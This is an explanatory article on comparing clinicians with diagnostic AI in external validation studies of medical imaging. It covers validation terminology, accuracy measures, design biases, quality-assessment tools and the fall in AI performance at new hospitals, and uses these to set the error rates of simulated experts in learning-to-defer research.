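# Clinicians and AI in External Validation Studies of Medical Imaging: The Performance Gap and Its Use in Simulating Experts

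## What the comparison is and what it is used for

Diagnostic AI for medical images is software that takes a scan or photograph and returns a score for how likely a disease is. Developers test it against known diagnoses, and some also ask clinicians to read the same images. Comparing the software's performance with the clinicians' helps a hospital decide whether the software is good enough to buy. Researchers who need a clinician but do not have one also use the comparison to simulate one.

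Some AI systems diagnose some images alone and pass the rest to a radiologist. To test such a system, a team has to know what the radiologist would have answered on any image that might be passed on. Public image collections often include a diagnosis for each image but not these answers, and few projects can pay radiologists to supply them for a collection as large as CheXpert, one of the best known, which has 224,316 chest radiographs. Teams usually simulate the expert instead, with a short program that copies the true diagnosis but gets it wrong at a chosen rate. The program is easy to write, but the rate is hard to choose.

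In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called FairHAI that uses simulated clinicians. They set the clinicians' error rate about 3% lower than the AI's, citing gaps between clinicians and AI in external validation. Whether a choice like this is sound depends on what kind of test produced the gap, what the test measured and who the clinicians were.

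### Internal and external validation

A diagnostic model goes through three steps. In training, developers fit the model to labelled images. In tuning, they adjust its settings and pick the best version. In testing, they measure the finished model's performance, preferably on images not used in the first two steps.

Internal validation tests a model on held-out patients from the same source as its training data, such as a fifth of one hospital's scans set aside at the start. External validation tests the finished model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its development data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of why the second test is needed. Developers train a model to predict infection after knee replacement, using data from a private hospital whose patients are young and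 mostly healthy. The model does well there, so they offer it to a public hospital where many patients have other illnesses. Its predictions may be misleading at the public hospital because these patients are unlike any in its training data. Testing on held-out patients from the private hospital would not have revealed the problem.

The word "validation" means different things in medicine and machine learning. In medicine it suggests proof that a finished product works. In machine learning it usually refers to tuning, so a "validation set" is the data developers used to choose their settings. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, read 201 papers on deep learning in medical imaging that used the word for some step of development. In 58.7% of them it meant tuning alone, in 36.8% it meant testing alone, and in 4.5% it meant both. A third of the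 papers had no held-out test data. So a "validation accuracy" of 94% may come from a fair test of a finished model, or from the same images the developers tuned it to do well on. Anyone who derives a simulated expert's accuracy from the AI's error rate has to find out which kind of data that rate came from.

Published guidance differs on how to use the word "validation". *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, a reporting checklist for studies that extract numerical features from images, reserves "validation set" for tuning data. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, a tutorial, uses "validation data" for the data on which a trained model is internally tested. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) discourages the word and prefers "internal testing" and "external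 testing". *Reporting Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Studies in Healthcare* (Park and Suh, 2024) notes that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for prediction models in general, recommends "evaluation" instead. Both CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI still distinguish internal from external tests.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, uses "validation" in the medical sense. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) defines validation as objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, and asks companies not to use the word for training or tuning. According to the draft, AI developers often use "internal testing" for a part of tuning, which is not what CLAIM means by the term. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for the coming fiscal year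 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The term "external" is also imprecise. *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI in the care of kidney failure, classes a split by date within one hospital's dataset as internal, but accepts a separate dataset from a later period at the same site as external. Even by this broad definition, only 22 of 83 studies of learning-based systems had an external test. A stricter definition that requires data from a different site is more useful for judging how well software works elsewhere, because a later dataset from the same hospital tends to have the same scanners and the same kind of patient.

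### The measures, on 200 invented images

In this example, one clinician reads 200 images, 40 from patients with the disease and 160 from patients without it, and answers yes or no for each. The AI gives each image a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as a yes. The table shows three such thresholds.

| Reader | Diseased images called diseased (of 40) | Healthy images called healthy (of 160) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
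|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 34 | 144 | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| AI, high threshold | 30 | 152 | 75% | 95% | 91% |
| AI, middle threshold | 36 | 136 | 90% | 85% | 86% |
| AI, low threshold | 38 | 120 | 95% | 75% | 79% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases called diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases called healthy. Accuracy is the share of all cases called correctly. The clinician called 178 of the 200 cases correctly (34 + 144), for an accuracy of 89%.

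The same software has a different operating point (a pair of sensitivity and specificity values) at each threshold. The performance gap is the clinician's result minus the AI's on the same measure, in percentage points, so a positive gap means the clinician did better. At the middle threshold, the gap is −5 points on sensitivity, +5 on specificity and +3 on accuracy. The accuracy gap is −2 at the high threshold and +10 at the low one.

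One remedy is to compare sensitivity at equal specificity, or specificity at equal sensitivity. The PI-CAI challenge, an international comparison of AI with radiologists on prostate MRI summarised in *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, did both. The clinician in the table has a specificity of 90%, halfway between the AI's specificities at its high and middle thresholds. The AI's sensitivities at those two thresholds average 82.5%, so at equal specificity the clinician's sensitivity is 2.5 points higher.

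AUC measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every threshold, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Straight lines through the three operating points in the table give an AUC of about 0.925, so the AI correctly ranks about 5,920 of the 6,400 possible pairs of diseased and healthy images. This figure is not an accuracy and shouldn't be compared with the clinician's 89%. The AI's accuracy is below 92.5% at all three thresholds. A clinician who answers only yes or no has a single operating point and no curve, while one who grades suspicion on a scale has several points.

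All of these numbers require a reference standard, which is whatever counts as the true diagnosis, such as a biopsy, a period of follow-up or a panel of readers. Tejani and colleagues prefer this term to "ground truth" because in medicine the label may itself be uncertain. If some of the 40 "diseased" images are mislabelled, correct answers on them count as errors for both the clinician and the AI.

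Accuracy has a further weakness, and it matters a great deal for simulated experts, whose makers usually specify them by accuracy alone. It depends on how many of the patients are ill:

accuracy = sensitivity × share diseased + specificity × share healthy

Changing only the mix of images can reverse the gap between the clinician and the AI at its middle threshold, even though each reader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy images, both score 87.5% and the gap is zero. With 160 diseased and 40 healthy, the clinician scores 86% and the AI 89%, so a gap of +3 percentage points has become −3.

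Accuracy can mislead when most of the patients in a study have the disease. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (Ferreira, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) compared a licensed AI product with radiologists' reports on 959 men, 86.5% of whom had clinically significant cancer on biopsy. Both graded suspicion on the five-point PI-RADS scale. When grade 3 or above counted as positive, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.0%, a specificity of 20.9% and an accuracy of 85.9%. They wrongly flagged about four in five of the men without significant cancer, which the accuracy figure does not show. Labelling every man as having significant cancer would have given a slightly higher accuracy, 86.5%. If the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a group where 26% had the disease, their accuracy would be about 40%.

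The same study shows that the accuracy gap depends on the cut-off, because the same cut-off can put the AI and the clinicians at different operating points. Counting grade 3 or above as a yes gave the AI a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 37.2%. The accuracy gap ranged from about +2 at that cut-off to −7.5 when only grade 5 counted as a yes.

### Two ways of measuring the clinicians

Clinician results come from two kinds of source. One is the reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases outside routine care. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, divides the design into the imaging systems under comparison, the task, the readers, the cases and the reference standard. MRMC stands for multi-reader multi-case, the common design in which several people read many cases. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*,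 six readers, from residents to experts with experience of more than 1,000 cases, each read scans of the same 100 patients with and without AI help, which let the researchers measure how much the readers disagreed. *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes the PI-CAI reader study, which had a panel of radiologists and a registered protocol for testing whether AI was no worse than the panel.

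The other source of clinician readings is the hospital archive. For their accuracy comparison, Ferreira and colleagues took the reports that the hospital's radiologists had written during routine care, later ran the software on the same scans, and scored both against biopsy. Using existing reports is cheaper than collecting new readings, covers far more patients, and captures how radiologists work when a patient depends on the answer. But an archive usually has only one reading per patient, so researchers cannot tell whether an error came from a hard case or a weak reader.

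It also makes the reference standard depend partly on the clinicians. In the Ferreira study, a radiologist marked suspicious spots before the biopsy and the urologist aimed needles at them, but the software had no influence on where the needles went. The study included only men who had a biopsy, and men with a clear scan had one only if other signs still pointed to cancer. The count therefore probably leaves out many correct all-clears, which would help to explain the specificity of 20.9%. In the six-reader study, where 26% of the patients had significant cancer, specificity at the same cut-off was 73%. Sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when only the share of diseased cases changes, but in practice the kind of patient changes along with it.

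Clinicians and software may also work from different information. In the Ferreira study, the radiologists could use every image the hospital had taken, including contrast scans for 124 of the men, while the software used two types of image. This reflects hospital practice but makes the comparison less fair. A reader study can give both the same images, but its setting is artificial. The accuracy of a simulated expert therefore depends on which of these conditions its accuracy figure was measured under.

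### Learning to defer

The systems that need simulated experts mostly belong to a field called learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022). In its basic form, developers train two components together: a predictor, which makes the diagnosis, and a rejector, which decides whether to hand the case to a human. Training the rejector well takes some record of where the human is right and where the AI is right, which most image collections lack. Zhang and colleagues recount that early work used small collections of everyday images and simulated experts. The accuracy assumed for a simulated expert directly affects the result. If the AI from the table, which is 86% accurate, keeps a random half of the cases and passes on the rest, the pair scores 87.5% with an expert at 89% and 90.5% with an expert at 95%. The system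 is the same in both cases, but the score is three points higher. A trained rejector should do better than a random split, and how much better depends on how often the clinician and the AI are wrong on the same case.

To defend a figure such as 89% or 95%, a researcher must know how large the gap between clinicians and AI is on patients from other hospitals, and which performs better. The researcher must also establish whether a gap measured in other studies can be applied to a simulation with different patients, readers and software.

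## Choosing studies that compare clinicians and AI fairly

A published gap depends on the test's design as well as on how good the readers were. Six features of the design are worth checking in the methods section before using the number. Some faults raise the gap, which favors the clinicians, and others lower it, which favors the AI. Most examples below reuse the clinician from the 200 invented images (sensitivity 85%, specificity 90%) and the AI at its middle threshold (sensitivity 90%, specificity 85%).

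### Six checks on the set-up

Clinicians and AI should read images from the same patients. Suppose two equally good readers each find 90% of obvious cancers and 50% of subtle ones. One reads a set with 30 obvious and 10 subtle cancers and finds 32 of the 40, or 80%. The other reads a set with 10 obvious and 30 subtle cancers and finds 24, or 60%. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the patients. Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026), in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, cite an earlier review of 82 studies that compared deep learning with health professionals, only 14 of which tested both on the same external sample. Even when both read the same patients, a study can bias the comparison by dropping the images that the software could not process.

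The reference standard should come from something other than the opinion of similar readers, such as a biopsy or a follow-up long enough for a missed cancer to appear. A panel of clinicians tends to miss the same cases that other clinicians miss. The invented clinician missed 6 of the 40 diseased images. Suppose a panel would also miss 4 of those 6, and the AI finds all 4. With biopsy as the reference, the sensitivity gap is −5 percentage points. With the panel as the reference, those 4 images count as healthy and the AI's correct calls on them count as false alarms. The clinician then finds 34 of 36 (94%), the AI finds 32 of 36 (89%), and the gap is about +6.

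A reference standard can favour clinicians when it depends on their own earlier readings. In *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), ten expert readers at an Australian breast screening service re-read mammograms that they had already reported in the clinic. The study counted a mammogram as normal if two readers had both called it normal, without waiting for the next screening round, so a cancer that both had missed would count as a healthy image. Biopsy has a similar problem when only some patients get one. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from 2025, includes a study in which 46% of the patients had no biopsy and the researchers presumed them healthy. If patients skipped the biopsy because a radiologist had cleared them, the radiologist's misses count as correct answers, which shifts the gap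 in the radiologist's favour. The reference can also favour the AI. If the panel that sets it also labelled the training data, the software has learned to label images as the panel does, and a clinician who rightly disagrees with the panel is marked wrong.

The number of readers also matters, because radiologists' accuracy varies widely. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely how they interpret diagnostic mammograms* (2008) summarises a study of 123 radiologists and 35,895 mammograms, in which sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%. Some of that range is chance, since each radiologist contributed only about 290 mammograms on average and few of those would have shown cancer. Still, a handful of readers is a poor guide to the profession. If readers' sensitivities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four readers will usually fall within about 10 points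 of the true average, and the average of 26 readers within about 4. A 3-point gap between AI and four readers could therefore easily have the opposite sign for the profession as a whole.

A well-known study compared CheXNet, a pneumonia detector, with four radiologists on a test set with about 60 cases of pneumonia and reported that the software did significantly better. *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) re-analysed the published figures and put the radiologists' AUC at 0.73 (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.83). That interval includes the software's AUC of 0.77.

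Clinicians' seniority shifts the gap in a predictable direction, unlike small samples. For example, if three trainees each have an accuracy of 75% and one specialist has 91%, their average is 79%. An AI with an accuracy of 85% would be 6 percentage points more accurate than the group but 6 points less accurate than the specialist.

Clinicians in a hospital usually know why the patient came in and can look at earlier images. A test that withholds this information makes clinicians look worse and lowers the gap. If the invented clinician can no longer see that some suspicious spots have been there for years, and so flags 8 more of the 160 healthy patients, specificity falls from 90% to 85% and a gap of +5 disappears. In the Australian study, agreement between the test readings and the original clinical reports was 0.72 to 0.73 (1 is perfect) when the readers had earlier images, and 0.69 when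 they did not. Different readers did the test without earlier images, so the drop is only weak evidence. The Ferreira study instead favored the radiologists, who had more images than the software.

The developers should fix the AI's threshold before they see the test results, because choosing it afterwards lowers the gap. On the 200 invented images, a team that committed to the middle threshold would report an accuracy gap of +3, while a team that tried all three and kept the best would report −2. Comparing sensitivity at equal specificity also involves choosing a threshold on the test data. It is a fair way to compare how well clinicians and the AI can separate sick from healthy patients, but a hospital could not have known that threshold in advance.

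Finally, many studies include far more diseased cases than a clinic would see. Soh and colleagues report that about seven women in a thousand have cancer at breast screening, but cancers made up about 10% of their test sets. The accuracy gap depends on the mix of cases. The invented clinician and the AI tie when half the patients are diseased, but the gap is almost +5 when seven in a thousand are. Adding diseased cases therefore favours whichever side has the higher sensitivity, which is often the AI when its developers have chosen a low threshold. Readers may also start to flag more images once they realise how common disease is in the set, which raises their sensitivity and lowers their specificity.

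### Readers in a test and readers in the clinic

Even a study that passes all six checks measures people who know that no patient depends on their answer. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists rated mammograms they had personally read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had read there. They had performed significantly better in the clinic than in the test, and had differed less from one another. If that holds generally, reader studies understate clinicians' performance relative to AI. For example, an AI that scores 88% would appear to beat clinicians who score 86% in a test, even if they score 89% at work.

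Soh and colleagues, by contrast, found that their readers' performance on a combined measure of detection was, if anything, higher in the test than in the clinic, and that neither sensitivity nor specificity changed significantly. They suggest that earlier studies gave readers extra help in the clinic, such as ultrasound images or detection software, but not in the test. That objection is reasonable, but their own design has a problem too. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, although five of the sets had fewer missed ones. Clinical sensitivity on such a set is about 50% by design. Some of the misses would have been momentary slips, so a second reading was likely to look better wherever it took place.

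Both studies are small and concern mammography only. It seems safest to assume that the laboratory effect could shift clinicians' measured performance by a few points in either direction, more probably downward, especially where the test withheld information. Tests may also require clinicians to do something they never do in practice. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer point to studies that had radiologists score lung nodules on a 100-point scale, although radiologists normally report a nodule as present or absent.

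### The average reader, the best reader and a consensus

"The clinicians" in a paper's headline may mean the average of the readers, the best reader or a team. Using the best reader gives the largest gap, but the top scorer among many readers usually owes part of that lead to luck. On 300 images, chance alone moves the score of a reader who is 85% accurate by about 2 points in either direction.

A consensus can differ from its members even more. Suppose that two readers, each with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, make their errors independently. If the pair flags an image whenever either reader does, its sensitivity is 98% and its specificity is 81%. If both must flag the image, they are 72% and 99%. If a third reader of the same skill settles disagreements, the team reaches 94% and 97%. Against the AI's 90% and 85%, a single reader has gaps of −5 and +5 percentage points, while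 the team of three has gaps of about +4 and +12. Real readers tend to misread the same images, so real teams gain less.

Whether a simulated expert should represent an average reader or a consensus of readers depends on who receives the deferred cases. If one radiologist on duty reads them, the average reader is the right model. Using a gap measured against a consensus would greatly overstate that radiologist's performance.

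### One point against a whole curve

Many papers draw the AI's full ROC curve, plot the clinicians' average as a single point, and conclude that the AI is better if the point falls below the curve. This gives the AI an advantage, because the curve bends outwards and the average of two different points on it always falls below it. Suppose a cautious clinician has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, while one who flags more cases has 95% and 75%. If the AI gets the same results at its high and low thresholds, both clinicians are on its curve. Their average is a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 85%. If the AI has a sensitivity of 90% at that specificity, the average clinician appears 5 points worse, even though each clinician matches the AI.

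Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend a method from meta-analysis that fits a summary curve through all the readers' points and compares its area with the AI's AUC. They applied it to several famous studies, mostly by reading the points off the published charts by eye. In a test of a skin cancer AI against 22 dermatologists, the dermatologists' average point fell below the AI's curve, which had an AUC of 0.94, but their summary curve had an AUC of 0.97. In a study of knee MRI, the AUCs were 0.937 for the AI and 0.953 for the clinicians, which was consistent with the original finding of no significant difference.

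The comparison can also favor the clinicians. A summary curve extends to thresholds that no reader in the study used, where its shape depends on the statistical model and may overstate their performance. The method matters even when readers give graded scores. For one set of mammograms in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), the radiologists' AUC was 0.934 when measured directly and 0.921 when fitted with a smooth curve. Comparing at a single point can also favor clinicians if the AI is weak there. A clinician with a sensitivity of 80% at a specificity of 95% beats the invented AI by 5 points. But a hospital that wants software to rule out disease would run it at a much lower threshold, and the 5-point difference is little help in comparing the two at that setting.

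Simulating an expert requires a single operating point. It is better to take that point from the readers' summary curve, at a specificity typical of clinicians in practice, than from the separate averages of sensitivity and specificity.

### What audits have found

The best-known audit, Nagendran and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence vs. clinicians* (2020), is now more than six years old. The reviewers searched the literature from 2010 to June 2019 and found 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with expert clinicians on medical images. Only nine were prospective, meaning that they collected their data after the study began, and six took place in a real clinical setting. The median number of experts was four. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be high in 58 of the 81 studies, and 95% did not give full access to their data. Yet 61 of the abstracts described the AI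 as at least as good as the clinicians, and only 31 of the studies included a call for further prospective work. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, drawing on the same audit, note that at least 70% of the publications reported simple averages of the readers' results, which tend to favour the AI.

These counts describe studies from the 2010s, so they are not a reliable guide to the field today. Later audits are narrower. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* (Santos and Amorim-Lopes, 2025) reviewed 56 studies of cancer models published from 2018 to 2022. All had external validation and some test of clinical usefulness, and the usefulness tests involved 499 clinicians in total. Most of the studies were retrospective, even though the review accepted only highly ranked journals.

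The ten prostate MRI studies in the 2025 meta-analysis were also all retrospective, yet it rated seven at low risk of bias and marked down another partly for being retrospective. Such ratings depend a good deal on who gives them. Kachmar and colleagues report that QUADAS-2, until recently the standard tool for these ratings, was used inconsistently across reviews of diagnostic AI. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review of AI-written medical reports, rated none of its 101 studies at low risk of bias and 72 at high risk. Those studies mostly concern the quality of written reports, so the figures are only a rough guide to diagnostic comparisons.

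### A worked example: the radiology fellowship exam

Radiologists in the UK must pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists exam before they can practise as consultants. In one part, candidates have 35 minutes to judge 30 radiographs and must get 27 right to pass. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave this test to a commercial AI product and to 26 radiologists who had passed the exam within the previous year.

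The college declined to share old exam papers, so the team used ten mock exams that the lead author had written for trainees, with 300 radiographs covering all parts of the body. About half were normal, and the rest showed one abnormality each. Two consultant radiologists had checked the answers, using follow-up images where these existed. The AI was Smarturgences, from the French company Milvue, trained on more than 600,000 chest and bone radiographs. None of the 300 exam radiographs had been used to develop it, which makes this an external validation. The nearest comparable study, with 20 readers and 4,568 radiographs, used only an internal test.

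The software could not interpret 41 of the images, mainly because it was not built for skulls, spines and abdomens. The team therefore scored it in four ways.

| Treatment of the 41 images | AI accuracy | Radiologists' average accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out for everyone | 79.5% | 84.8% | +5.3 |
| AI answers "normal" | 77.3% | 85.2% | +7.9 |
| AI answers "abnormal" | 73.7% | 85.2% | +11.5 |
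| AI marked wrong | 68.7% | 85.2% | +16.5 |

The gap triples from the first row to the last, even though the software and readers are the same. The last row scores the software the way a human would be scored on the exam for leaving an answer blank. The first row is more useful for a simulated expert, because a system that defers can send every unreadable image to a person without comparing the AI with the clinician.

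On the images that the AI could read, almost all of the gap was in specificity, which was 75.2% for the AI and 87.3% for the radiologists. Sensitivity was 83.6% for the AI and 84.1% for the radiologists. The software labels each finding as certain or doubtful, and the team counted both as positive. If the team had counted only the certain findings, the radiologists' lead in sensitivity would have grown from 0.5 to 17.4 percentage points, and the AI would have gone from 12.1 points behind in specificity to 3.1 points ahead. The AI's accuracy would barely have changed, at 79.2%.

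The gap in this study also depends on which radiologists the AI is compared with. Their accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 91.9%, so the best radiologist was 12.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI and the weakest was 3.4 points less accurate. The AI ranked 26th out of 27 and passed two of the ten exams, while the average radiologist passed four.

The study's main caveat is that its mock exams may have been harder than the real one. All 26 radiologists had recently passed the real exam but passed an average of only four of the ten mock exams, which suggests that the mocks were harder. The radiologists thought so too, giving them average ratings between 6.0 and 7.4 on a scale where 5 meant as hard as the real exam. Harder images lower everyone's score, so 84.8% is probably too low an estimate of how these radiologists perform on ordinary cases, but it is unclear whether harder images widen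 or narrow the gap between radiologists and AI. The radiologists also worked unsupervised and at a time of their choosing, perhaps with less effort than in an exam.

Other features of the design push the gap in known directions. Radiologists set the reference standard, which may favour radiologists. The AI lost the mark whenever it reported more than one abnormality, as an exam candidate would, although an extra finding might matter less in a clinic. Neither the radiologists nor the AI had the patient's history, which probably lowered the radiologists' scores more, since the AI works from the image alone. About half the images were abnormal. With the sensitivities and specificities above, the accuracy gap would be about +6 if half the patients had an abnormality and about +10 if only a fifth did.

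### Tools for judging studies

Researchers have turned checks like these into two kinds of formal tools. Reporting guidelines list what a paper should disclose, and risk-of-bias tools help a reviewer judge whether the design could have distorted the result. Kachmar and colleagues warn against confusing them, because a paper can describe a bad design in full.

STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. In *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2021), Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues explained that the 2015 STARD checklist did not cover how developers prepare data and build models, or the shifting meaning of "validation". The final version, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, was published in September 2025. Kachmar and colleagues write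 that under this guideline, research teams should report the origin of the data and how they divided it, the version of the model, the conditions under which it ran, and how its output became a diagnosis. The last item should show whether the team fixed the threshold in advance. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a 2026 review, notes that the guideline is long and will only help if journals and researchers adopt it. Many current comparisons also predate it.

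QUADAS-AI, planned as the matching risk-of-bias tool, was announced in 2021. Its planners said in their protocol, *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (2024), that they would finish it by the end of 2024. Kachmar and colleagues searched for a finished version as late as 30 September 2026 and found none. They did find a 2026 dental review that described its ratings as QUADAS-AI but cited only the 2021 announcement, so papers that claim to have used the tool need checking.

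QUADAS-3, released in February 2026, is the tool to use for now. According to the University of Bristol, which hosts it, reviewers first describe the ideal trial for their question and then judge each real study in four areas: participants, index test (the test under evaluation), target condition and analysis. Its most useful change from QUADAS-2 is that reviewers rate a particular accuracy estimate rather than the whole study. The fellowship exam study, for example, has four accuracy figures for the same software, so a reviewer has to name the one being judged.

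Reviewers use QUADAS-3 to rate one test at a time. For a comparison, the University of Bristol recommends adding QUADAS-C, a 2021 extension that needs some adaptation to work with QUADAS-3. Its questions include whether both tests were applied to the same patients and whether each reading was blind to the other. QUADAS-C does not cover comparisons between separate studies that each tested only clinicians or only AI. It also does not assess whether the patients and readers resemble those a simulation is meant to represent. QUADAS-3 has a separate judgement for that, which reviewers should make for the clinicians' figure as well as the AI's.

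## Allowing for the fall in AI accuracy at another hospital

Diagnostic AI usually does worse on patients from a new hospital than on held-out patients from the hospital that supplied its training data. Clinicians' results may not fall too, so the gap between AI and clinicians at the new hospital can differ from the gap in the developers' own test, or even reverse.

### The size of the fall

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 83 studies from 2015 to early 2021 that tested radiology software on outside data. Of the 86 algorithms in these studies, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data than in the internal test. On a scale from 0 to 1, such as AUC, 42 algorithms (49%) fell by at least 0.05, which the reviewers called modest, and 21 of those (24% of the total) fell by at least 0.10, which they called substantial. On the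 200 invented images, an AUC fall of 0.10 would mean that the AI wrongly ranked another 640 of the 6,400 pairs of diseased and healthy images.

A few algorithms improved, four of them by at least 0.05, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a news report on the review. The reviewers doubted that these gains meant much. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes their explanation that the largest gain came on a public set of breast ultrasound images full of very straightforward examples.

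No feature of the studies significantly predicted the size of the fall, not even the amount of training data or the number of hospitals that supplied it. This is surprising, since more varied training data should help. The external test sets were much smaller than the development sets, so chance may have hidden any pattern.

Studies from 2015 to 2019 show a similar fall. In the RAISE review, Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022, *Radiology artificial intelligence*) found 77 studies with comparable internal and external results. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 60 of the 77 lost 10% or less. The average mixes several measures, including AUC, accuracy and the Dice score, which measures how well the software's outline of an organ or tumour overlaps with an expert's. Subtracting 6 points from an AI's accuracy is therefore a poor way to guess its accuracy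 elsewhere. The reviewers also warn of publication bias. If it is present, the true average loss is probably larger.

*Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) pooled a sensitivity of 89% from 15 studies with internal tests and 83% from eight with external tests. The AUCs were 0.93 and 0.90 respectively. The 6-point difference in sensitivity is hard to interpret because the two averages come from largely different algorithms, and results varied enormously within each group. Part of it may also come from stricter thresholds rather than worse software, since specificity was higher in the external tests (85% against 83%).

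There is little evidence on newer software. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six CT and MRI studies published since 2022 that met their criteria, with a median AUC fall of about 0.03. The largest change was in the specificity of a neck fracture detector, which fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older trauma patients, while its sensitivity held steady (85% and then 86%). That study had only 50 patients without a fracture, so chance alone could move the 70% by about 12 points either way.

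### Why the software does worse

One cause of the fall is that hospitals use different scanners and settings. Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran a public lung nodule detector on 21 CT scans containing 126 nodules, then altered the scans to mimic other settings. Adding the noise of a lower radiation dose cut sensitivity from 45% to about 42%. Averaging neighbouring slices to imitate 5 mm slices cut it to 26%. The sample was small and the detector was weak to begin with, but the mechanism is clear, because a small nodule in a thick slice blurs into the lung around it.

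Hospitals also differ in their patients. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish screening mammograms. All three did better on women over 70 than on those in their forties, and better on fatty breasts than on very dense ones. The same software would therefore look worse at a hospital with younger patients, even if the equipment were identical.

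Accuracy also depends on disease prevalence, the share of patients who are ill. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt the CheXNet pneumonia detector and tested it on chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. A model trained at Mount Sinai had an accuracy of 61.7% there and 18.4% on the NIH images, with the threshold set each time to give 95% sensitivity. If pneumonia had been equally common in both test sets, accuracy on the NIH images would have been about 45%. Weaker detection therefore accounts for about 16 points of the 43-point fall, and the difference in prevalence accounts for the other 27.

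The three sources also labelled their images in different ways. At Indiana, people labelled the images by hand from the radiologists' reports. The NIH used software with handwritten rules to search its reports. For Mount Sinai, the researchers trained a text model on 405 reports that labelled pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Some of Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate probably reflects this looser definition rather than sicker patients.

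In cancer screening, the labels depend on how long researchers wait for a missed cancer to appear. Schurz and colleagues scored the same readings by Swedish radiologists against four follow-up periods. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% for cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram, 73% within 24 months, 54% within 36 months and 33% within 48 months. The AI systems matched the radiologists at 36 months and trailed them at shorter periods, because most cancers found in a short follow-up are ones the radiologists caught. Two hospitals with different follow-up periods could therefore report different gaps between radiologists and AI, even with equally good radiologists and the same software.

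The last cause is that models rely on cues unrelated to the disease. Zech and colleagues trained one model on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from both together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did better on the mixture because it could tell the hospitals apart, and almost all the pneumonia cases were at one of them. Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another model identified the source of more than 99.9% of the two hospitals' images, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right. On images from Indiana, where telling those hospitals apart was no help, the pooled model's AUC was 0.815.

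The team then tested this explanation. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall share of pneumonia at 5%. When the share was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain in any other way. Training and testing within one hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, software could tell emergency department X-rays from those taken on the wards every time, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia.

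### When the ranking holds but the threshold does not

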